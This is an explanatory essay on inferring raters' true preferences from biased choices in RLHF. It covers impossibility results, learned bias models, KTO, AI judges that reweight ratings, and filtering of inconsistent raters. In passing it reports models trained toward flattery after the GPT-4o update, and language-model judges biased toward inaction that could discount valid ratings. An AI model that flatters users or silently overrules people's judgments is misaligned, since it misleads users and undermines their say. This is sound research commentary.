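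Evans and colleagues also gave their program three walks by one person. Two ended at the donut shop, and one ended at the café after a detour that avoided the shop. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same walks also thought the person preferred it. A model that assumes people make only random errors infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the café as a mistake. Both figures are close to even, so three walks don't settle the question. But with more walks in the same proportion, that model would assign a higher and higher probability to the person preferring donuts.

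Other planners can explain Alice's walk. She may not have known about the closer branch. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models such lapses with a fast system that suggests an action and a slower one that adjusts it with effort. Even a perfectly patient person could behave like Alice if distant rewards were hard to picture clearly. That person would not want help resisting donuts, whereas an impatient one might be grateful for it.

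A rater might start a shift intending to read every answer, but by the fortieth pair be judging answers by their length. That rater is in a similar position to Alice, and the developer has to decide whether the early or late choices are better evidence of what the rater wants.

### Learning from bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people's preferences are often easier to infer than rational people's, provided the observer understands the bias. In one of their simulations, a driver merges into another lane, and an observer tries to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the preferences, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges normally. An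 observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can narrow the four possibilities down to the equivalent of two.

Random error can be informative in the same way. A rater who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is. A rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 2, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference.

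Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small artificial problems. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made behavior more informative than perfect rationality, provided the observer correctly modeled how the person made decisions. An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could end up worse informed than before seeing any behavior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still worked better than assuming noise, which is encouraging for a developer who knows that raters overvalue length but not by how much.

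All of these people were simulated, because to test the method on real people, researchers would need to know what those people want, and any way of finding out would rely on assumptions about their biases. This problem affects the whole field.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

No developer will have an exact model of raters, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can badly distort the inferred reward. When there is a continuous range of possible actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the assumed planner predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the maximum. Their construction changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since it is like a rater following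 the choice formula on every pair of answers except the ones in the training set.

They also proved a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average difference between the person's behavior and the planner's predictions, taken over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply behavior distinguishes one set of wants from another. Halving D halves the bound, so improving the planner should improve the inferred reward.

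This result requires, roughly, that wanting something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, valuing chocolate even more should not make them pick vanilla. Many biases meet this condition, but a rater who becomes suspicious of answers that look too polished would violate it.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program estimated the pad's location more accurately as the researchers made its model of the players' planning closer to how they really behaved. The game set the goal, though, so the researchers already knew what the players were trying to do. The researchers' proofs also assume that a single reward fits the behavior best.

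### Learning the bias from data

A program could learn how people plan from their behavior, instead of assuming a particular bias in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people, some impatient, overconfident or prone to random errors, who moved around grids where some squares were valuable. A program inferred the squares' values, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward an agent could collect by acting on those inferences.

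| Planner used to infer the values | Average share of possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be rational with random error | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks in which the program knew the values | 89.5% |
| Learned without known values, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |

Both learned planners did better on average than the assumed ones, but all four used a neural network that planned only approximately. For a simulated person with no bias, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the better-informed learned planner. Better networks might close this gap, but the learned planners would still need known values or a rational starting point.

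### Beliefs, memory and practice

Some apparent errors come from what people believe rather than how they decide. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who compares two partial drives by a self-driving car. One follows a short road along a cliff, and the other takes a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better only if the car can drive it reliably.

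Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quick arrival is worth 1, a crash −1 and the safe road 0. A rater who believes that the car will manage the cliff road 90% of the time values that road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the car will really manage it only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2. The rater wants the right thing and reasons correctly, but training on this preference still teaches the car to take a bad risk.

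Dandekar and colleagues keep the usual choice formula but make the value of each option depend on how the rater expects the system to act afterwards. In an experiment, simple priming about the system's abilities changed which options people preferred. So a developer who does not know what raters believe about the system could mistake their pessimism about it for a preference for caution.

Memory can have a similar effect. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on what they remember but whose memories fade. Someone looking for a lost phone may check several odd places for this reason. In a simulated maze, a person had to remember an object to choose the right exit. The program needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how quickly the memory faded, which would help an assistant decide whether to give a reminder or direct advice. But the researchers had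 given the program the maze, the goal and the general form of forgetting, so it did not have to infer what the person wanted.

People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how well an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still working out, for example, which films they enjoy. The researchers assumed only that the person's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing the person's most recent choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options, because someone can meet this assumption while hardly ever choosing them. That would be a problem for a reward model, which has to score every answer.

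### Prospect theory as a training formula

Researchers have applied Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) directly to AI training. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

*KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses this idea to train language models on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, without needing pairs. *SLIME* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces, for each answer, as:

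- Desirable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- Undesirable: λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here r measures how much more likely the model is to write the answer than it was before this training, z₀ is the reference point, and σ is the logistic function from the choice model. β controls how quickly the curve flattens and is not an estimate of anyone's rationality. With β and λ_D both at 1, raising r from z₀ to z₀ + 1 reduces the loss on a desirable answer by 0.23, but raising r from z₀ + 3 to z₀ + 4 reduces the loss by only 0.03. This flattening corresponds to the diminishing effect of gains in prospect theory.

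In its developers' experiments, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that use pairs of answers. The developers suggest that such formulas work partly because they reflect human biases in decision making. Gigerenzer has long complained that utility models of this kind, including prospect theory, can fit choices people have already made, because they have adjustable parameters, but predict new choices poorly. Kahneman and Tversky also developed prospect theory largely from gambles with stated odds, which are small worlds, while a rater who marks an answer as undesirable is not choosing between gambles.

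The complaint weakens the psychological explanation for KTO's success, but it doesn't show that KTO is a bad training method, because KTO borrows the shape of a curve and doesn't estimate any rater's preferences. A curve that flattens also limits the influence of extreme examples, some of which may be mislabeled, and *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports that KTO handles noisy data well. Developers can also adjust λ_D and λ_U to compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other, a use unrelated to how much people dislike losses.

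### Why behavior can't separate wants from biases

All of these methods assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

They define a person's policy, π, as what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner, p, takes a reward and produces a policy. A planner and a reward together explain the person's behavior if

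π = p(R)

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies this equation. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives. Behavior therefore can't rule out any reward.

More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. An AI system also has no safe way to act without knowing what the person wants. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward, compared with the best it could have done, is at least half of the worst possible loss.

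The bread rater shows what this means in practice. Suppose the rater picks the long answer 62% of the time. Each of these explanations predicts exactly that:

| Planner | What the rater wants |
| --- | --- |
| Picks the better answer, with random error | The long answer, by 0.5 |
| Adds 1 for length, then picks with random error | The short answer, by 0.5 |
| Tries to pick the worse answer, with random error | The short answer, by 0.5 |
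| Picks the long answer 62% of the time regardless | Anything at all |

Most people would rightly dismiss the last two explanations immediately, but they could not justify this by pointing to the rater's choices.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit:

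- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π says and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account the person is perfectly rational, and a smoker who wishes to quit wants every cigarette.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever π says and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person always does what they least want to do.

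Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be turned into the policy by adding a short instruction to run its planner on its reward, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Each absurd explanation can be built from the policy with another short instruction, so none of them is much more complex than the simplest explanation.

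A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p and R describe someone who wants good bread and makes some mistakes, −p and −R describe someone who wants bad bread but is so bad at getting it that they behave in exactly the same way. An AI system that accepted the second description would work against everything the person wanted.

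Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though he has the one hand that beats it. She calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call therefore fits both wanting to win the hand and wanting to lose it. Looking at how she reached the decision might show which she wanted, but only if the observer already knows what the parts of her reasoning refer to.

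The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it probably is, because it has to record the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong about this, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its opposite.

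People nevertheless infer each other's wants all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which can't be learned from observing behavior alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* relied on two such assumptions. One version of its program assumed that people are close to rational, and the other assumed that the researchers knew what people wanted in some tasks.

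### What each side of the dispute would assume

The heuristics-and-biases program provides an assumption of this kind when it treats a norm as a description of what people would want if they made no mistakes. If we assume that wants are consistent over time, we attribute Alice's reversal to the planner rather than to what she wants. We do the same with a patient's reaction to hearing about deaths rather than survivors if we assume that wants don't depend on wording.

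We can't tell from consistency alone which of two conflicting choices to trust. Alice's plan at the start of her walk and her choice at the donut shop can't both reflect a fixed ranking. Evans and colleagues trust the plan because they take the undiscounted values to be her real preferences. That further assumption is reasonable for many people on a diet. A bread rater who always prefers longer answers is already consistent, so the developer needs another norm, such as accuracy or endorsement on reflection, to attribute the length bonus to the planner rather than to the rater's preferences.

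Ecological rationality suggests assuming that people's rules served their goals fairly well in the environment where they learned them, then asking which goals those might be. If the bread rater learned to trust length from people who write more when they know more, the rule probably served a wish for informative answers. A padded answer doesn't satisfy that wish, so a developer should attribute the length bonus to the planner. In this case, the two programs can reach the same conclusion.

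They are more likely to disagree about choices that change with the context. Suppose a rater prefers the four-paragraph bread answer to the two-sentence one, then reverses that choice after seeing a third answer that explains the problem fully in one sentence. Under a standard model of consistent preference, the reversal would be an error, because adding an option should not change the ranking of the other two. On an ecological reading, the rater has learned from the third answer how little space the explanation needs, so the developer would keep the reversal and might give it more weight than the original choice.

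Gigerenzer would probably object to searching for R at all. If nobody can list the possible outcomes, people may not have stable values for all of them and may rely on rules of thumb instead. An inferred reward would then summarize those rules, and might not apply to answers unlike any the rater has seen.

### Making the best use of limited thought

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, offers a more exact assumption. It says that people use the strategy with the best balance between results and mental effort:

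best strategy = the one with the highest (expected reward − cost of thinking)

This approach can explain many biases as sensible savings. Suppose going by length takes a rater 20 seconds and finds the better bread answer 70% of the time, while careful reading takes 3 minutes and finds it 90% of the time. If a correct choice is worth V and each minute costs c, going by length is the better strategy when

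0.7V − c/3 > 0.9V − 3c

or when V is less than about 13c. So a rater who goes by length considers a correct choice worth less than about 13 minutes of their time.

This rules out the rater who tries to pick the worse answer. But we can infer only the ratio of V to c from the choice, so we can't tell whether the rater cares little about the bread or is very short of time. The calculation also assumes that the rater wants the better answer. Someone who likes long answers would behave the same way, as would someone who doesn't mind thinking and wants exactly what they chose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies a related case, in which an analyst tries to infer both what people value and how much they mind the effort of attention, and describes such inverse problems as ill-posed.

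Gigerenzer rejects the approach for a different reason. Finding the best balance between accuracy and effort can take more information and calculation than ignoring the limits, since a person has to know the value of each further piece of information before deciding whether to look for it. Nobody can know this under uncertainty. Defenders can reply that people need not do the calculation themselves, because experience could have taught them a good strategy. This is plausible for tasks with frequent feedback, but raters rarely find out whether they chose well.

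In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to solve problems written by a language model, so they didn't have to design a heuristic or an optimal strategy by hand. They asked the language model for about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as estimating someone's weight from the calories they consume, and did the same for sorting items into categories. About 75% of the relationships in the prediction problems were straight lines, mostly sloping upward.

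The network developed several human tendencies, such as learning rising lines more easily than falling ones and making estimates that were too low outside the range it had seen. In one experiment, people looked at scatter plots and drew the curves they thought lay behind them. Beyond the range of the data, the squared difference between the network's predictions and people's curves was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network trained on problems from a hand-designed formula. Across 15 experiments, the approach predicted people's behavior better than several established models.

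This is good evidence for the ecological view that some apparent biases reflect the problems people usually face. But it doesn't provide the missing assumption about what people want, because every invented problem came with a correct answer, which the network learned to find. To model bread raters this way, Jagadish and colleagues would first have to decide what counts as a correct choice between two answers.

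Armstrong and Mindermann object to inferring people's goals from evolution by treating biases as good strategies for the environments in which humans evolved. They argue that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. A taste for sugar probably helped people survive when food was scarce, so by evolution's standard Alice was right to eat the donut, and her wish to go to the café was the error. Ecological rationality does not have to make this assumption, since people can learn rules that serve their own goals, but someone still has to find out what those goals are.

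### What good predictions leave open

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. A similar model of raters would be useful to developers, but it would not show what raters want. Even if it perfectly predicted that the bread rater would pick the long answer 62% of the time, all four explanations in the table would fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes perfect prediction, so better prediction would not solve this problem.

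The grid experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. The researchers also ran the program that learned without known values from a random starting point instead of a rational one. This version predicted what people would do after the walls of the grid had moved better than any other they tested. For the unbiased person, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version with the rational starting point. But acting on the values it inferred earned an average of only 2.6% of the possible reward. The planner and the values had adapted to each other during training, so the values predicted behavior well with that planner but were almost useless without it.

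Accurate predictions of behavior can still rule out planners that don't match it. A model like Centaur might also predict what raters would say after rereading both answers with plenty of time. Their later judgment would just be more behavior, and a developer who trusts it over their first click is making the same normative assumption as Shah and colleagues do when they appeal to reflection.

A developer could also use tasks where the goal is known, as in the grid experiments. For instance, the developer could measure how much length distorts raters' choices about accuracy by using pairs of answers that specialists have already checked for factual errors. But subtracting that amount from ratings of helpfulness would assume that raters use the same planner for both questions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* warns that people may have different biases in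 different tasks, and ecological rationality gives a reason to expect this. A rater looking for errors may sensibly distrust a long answer because it makes more claims, then prefer the same answer when asked which one would help more.

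## Discounting or discarding judgments thought to be biased

A developer who can't work out what a rater wanted may still have reason to distrust a particular choice. The developer picks a standard, looks for choices that depart from it, and then gives them less weight, switches them to the other answer, or deletes them. Which answer wins can depend on which of these corrections the developer uses, as well as on which choices they judge to be biased. Suppose ten raters compare the bread answers and six pick the long one, but the developer decides that three of those six chose by length alone. Deleting the three leaves the short answer ahead by 4 to 3, and switching them leaves it ahead by 7 to 3, but halving their weight leaves the long answer ahead by 4.5 to 4.

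### An AI judge that sets β

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues use an AI model as a judge of the raters. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this estimate into a value of β for that comparison alone:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k controls how abruptly β falls as D rises. For their larger data set, the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, which makes β close to 1 or close to 0 for most values of D. If the judge puts the probability of bias at 0.3, β is logistic(3), or about 0.95. At 0.5, β is logistic(−3), or about 0.05.

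Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the reward model fits these choices best by scoring the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge assigns a β of 0.5 to each biased choice and 0.3 to the correct one, the best fit scores the correct answer 2.6 higher.

It matters that D describes the choice and not the question. Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β whenever the question seemed likely to trigger a bias, whichever answer the rater chose. This did no better than leaving β at 1, as expected, because reducing the weight of all four choices equally still lets the majority win.

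It makes more sense to read the new β as the weight that the developer gives to a choice after seeing it than as a measure of rationality. In the standard choice model, the chances of picking each answer add up to 100%. If the correct answer is better by 1, the values above imply a 72% chance of picking it and a 49% chance of picking the other one, which add up to 121%.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to elicit cognitive biases, and paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question. The raters were simulated, and in the main experiment three labels per question favored the biased answer and one favored the correct answer. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a small language model, and counted how often that model answered new questions correctly.

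| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. Other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1. On a smaller data set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed β, but that test had only 21 questions. The correction had little effect on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

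### How much the judge contributed

With one label in each direction, the labels don't indicate which answer is correct, so the 82.7% in the top row must come from the judge, which could tell the biased answer from the correct one 82.2% of the time. The experiment shows that a fairly accurate judge can overrule a mistaken majority, but not that the method does better with human choices than the judge would alone, because the researchers compared it only with fixed and random values of β.

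The researchers also used answer keys to choose k and θ for the larger data set, and to find the kinds of bias on which the judge's scores tended to be backwards, so that they could reverse those scores. This took 20 checked examples for each kind of bias. A developer with ratings of answers about bread has no such key, and would have to pay specialists to make one.

The method helped only when the judge could detect the bias. On the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed β. On the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most 1 point higher, though the judge's random guesses at least did no further damage.

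A judge that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous. Suppose it puts the probability of length bias at 0.5 when a rater picks the longer answer and at 0.3 when a rater picks the shorter one. Under the formula, a choice of the short answer then counts about twenty times as much as a choice of the long one, so the reward model will favor the short answer unless more than 95% of raters pick the long one. If the long answer is better and 90% of raters pick it, the correction makes the reward model favor the worse answer.

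### Which answers counted as correct

The paper opens with the Linda problem and treats the choice of the feminist bank teller as a plain error. If a rater took "probable" to mean "plausible", as some people seem to, the judge would be discounting a reasonable answer to a different question. But this affects only a small part of the results. The smaller data set, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has 205 questions, and only 15 of them test the conjunction fallacy.

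The larger data set raises a harder problem. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built it from invented management decisions for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In one test of anchoring, a marketing manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version contains only that question. In the other, the question follows one about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The test measures bias by comparing a model's answers to the two versions, and no percentage is right in itself. Horter and colleagues treated the least biased option by this measure as the correct answer, so for questions like this one, "correct" means unaffected by the 87% figure.

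In the test, a random generator supplied the 87, so the number held no information about the answer. Someone who hears the number from a colleague might sensibly treat it as a hint, for the same reason that patients listen to how a surgeon frames a risk. A model that learns to ignore random numbers like the 87 will do well on the test, but it may also ignore a number that a colleague mentioned for a good reason.

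The researchers' general argument for removing heuristics from AI systems is that people use them to save time, and a language model isn't short of time in the same way, so it doesn't need to inherit them. This is convincing for a rater who judges responses by length at the end of a long shift, but less convincing for rules like take-the-best, whose accuracy with small samples has nothing to do with saving time.

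Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, broaden the ecological objection. Correcting a bias requires choosing a replacement, and they argue that the result is not neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one. A car with a bias toward inaction stays on course. Removing the bias means programming the car to swerve, which is also a moral position. They suggest that developers might keep the biases that work well in practice, but point out that somebody then has to decide what working well means in each setting. A developer may therefore be right to correct a bias, but has to defend the new standard with more than the fact that the original choice was biased.

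### Answers with no opinion behind them

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which biases can hide. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have such preferences. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Paul Slovic later described constructed preferences, which people form as they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind.

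In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to raters. They searched PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, for cases in which one person gave exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example of one person's scores | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
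| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
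| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 2% | Use it for training |

The percentages cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also relied partly on content to classify the cases. They counted the scores for "Hello" as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. That seems right for scores of 10 and 100, but someone else might have classified some of the other cases differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

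From an ecological point of view, constructing a preference on the spot isn't a defect. Someone who has never considered how a chatbot should discuss a celebrity has to use the cues available, and may use them well. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say that if a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. They want developers to distinguish such weak preferences from answers that reflect no preference, and from answers that depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options.

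### Removing inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking figures come from a second data set. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured each person's inconsistency within each theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's scores picked at random

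They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points.

The paper's appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent raters, so if these groups are equal halves, dropping one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To study majorities, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. These add up to 28, or just under 19%, which is probably where the headline number comes from.

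Even 11% would matter to a developer. But Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A modest change in the average will reverse far more verdicts on such requests than on clear cases.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Suppose five requests about child safety range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five a 90 because the topic is alarming. Suppose also that each rater's scores on requests picked at random from the whole data set vary as much as the first rater's five scores do. The first rater then has an inconsistency of 1 and the second has 0, so the filter would remove the rater who noticed the differences between the requests and keep the one who judged by topic alone.

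This could also explain why the consistent raters gave higher scores, since people who react to the topic will give high scores to harmless requests about alarming subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that inconsistent raters tend to judge permissively. Without an independent measure of harm, we can't tell from the data which group was closer to the truth.

Another of their tests compares requests with nearly the same meaning. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request that the researchers considered equivalent. The second request put more emphasis on power output, which someone who knows little about reactors could take for an ordinary engineering goal. That person may have a stable wish to prevent nuclear accidents but not know which request is dangerous. The test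 included only three such pairs, and a single researcher decided they were equivalent.

Repeating exactly the same item avoids most of these difficulties and is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeats would identify the person who scored "Hello" three different ways, but not a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". The researchers acknowledge this limit and leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

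### Tasks with undisputed answers

A defender of correction can reply that the standard isn't always in dispute. If a coin is fair, five heads in a row don't make tails more likely on the next toss, and Gigerenzer would agree, since this is a small world. A rater who prefers an answer claiming otherwise is mistaken. Twenty questions in Zhong and colleagues' data set are about the gambler's fallacy, and researchers can safely discount wrong answers to them.

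But when the right answer is this clear, the developer can usually supply it without estimating anyone's bias. Estimates of bias are more useful when an answer exists but is expensive to check. A developer with 10,000 ratings of medical answers and enough money for a doctor to check 500 could send the doctor the ones the judge rates most likely to be biased. The judge's mistakes would waste some of the doctor's time, but they wouldn't go straight into the training data.

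### What endorsement would look like

When there is no answer key, the usual defense of correcting a judgment is that the rater would accept the correction after thinking about it. Shah and colleagues rely on this kind of standard. Horter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. That supports looking beyond what a rater clicked in general, but it doesn't show that the bread rater would want a particular choice to count for less.

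Explaining the suspected bias and asking for the choice again isn't enough to show whether raters endorse the correction, since they may just give in to the developer. The developer also needs to try the opposite explanation. Suppose 100 raters who picked the longer of two answers about bread read a paragraph on how length can mislead, and 60 switch. Another 100, who picked the shorter answer, read an equally careful paragraph on how impatient readers undervalue thorough answers, and 50 switch. The 60 switches are then weak evidence that raters endorse the correction. They would be much stronger evidence if only 10 of the second group had switched.

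A week later, the developer could show the same raters new pairs without any reminder. Some would probably go back to choosing the longer answers. They may have fallen back into a habit they would like to break, or they may never have been persuaded. The developer would have to show them both of their choices and ask which one should count. It would also help to ask some raters before the job starts whether they want their choices discounted when they seem to be judging by length, since they would have no choice to defend yet.

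Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, trusting these later answers is still an assumption, but it is easier to defend when raters have heard both sides and their answers stay stable over time. The exercise tests endorsement only if the developer would count a rater's refusal to switch as evidence against the correction, rather than as further evidence of bias.

Reflection may also create a new preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that unsettled preferences may become firmer with deliberation. A rater who had no view on how long a baking answer should be could have a firm one after ten minutes of discussion. That view might well be a better basis for training than the original click, but the developer would not have recovered a preference the rater already had.

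### Paternalism

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism" when an AI model decides what is true despite a person's explicit feedback. They answer that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This reassures only readers who think those experiments used the right norms, which Gigerenzer disputes. The answer also fits their experiment better than it would fit ordinary training, because they built their data from questions designed to elicit known biases, whereas a model judging everyday ratings has to identify such situations itself.

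How much the paternalism objection matters depends on what the developer asked people to judge. If a company pays someone to say which of two answers is factually accurate, checking that person's work and discounting the errors isn't really paternalistic. Overruling users about which answer they liked better, for their own good, needs a stronger justification, though one sometimes exists. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI had good reason to think that users had clicked in favor of flattery that didn't serve them.

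Discounting is also hard to notice. A person whose rating counts for a twentieth of someone else's has been almost entirely overruled, but the rating is still in the data set, so the total number of ratings hasn't changed. A developer could at least publish how many choices the judge discounted and why.

The people whose judgments are discounted may also have something in common. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men and more educated people tended to give lower ratings. They argue that developers should treat this disagreement as information, and their models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a filter based on consistency may not single out people with particular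 traits. An AI judge that looks for bias could easily single them out, for instance if it treated a strong reaction to abusive content as an emotional error.

### Biases of the judge

If the judge is a language model, it may have biases of its own. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so asking whether to continue could produce different advice from asking whether to stop. 404 Media reports that the average difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

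With the settings in Horter and colleagues' experiment, a change of 0.2 in the judge's estimate is enough to move β from 0.95 to 0.05. If rewording the question shifted the estimate that much, the wording could decide whether a rater's choice counted. On the larger data set, the researchers sensibly asked the judge which of two answers was more biased, rather than whether a single answer was biased. They then asked again with the answers in reverse order and combined the results.

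This guards against a preference for "no" or for whichever answer comes first, but not against a preference for inaction. Suppose a user asks whether to report a manager for fraud, and a rater prefers the answer that recommends reporting over the one that recommends waiting. A judge biased toward inaction may label the rater's choice as biased whichever order is used.

The judge may have learned such a preference from ratings. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version that had only been through pretraining (in which a model learns to predict text) or in Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, quotes Maier's conclusion that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect or prevent these biases.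 Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute cognitive biases in language models more to pretraining than to fine-tuning, so the origin probably varies with the bias and the model.

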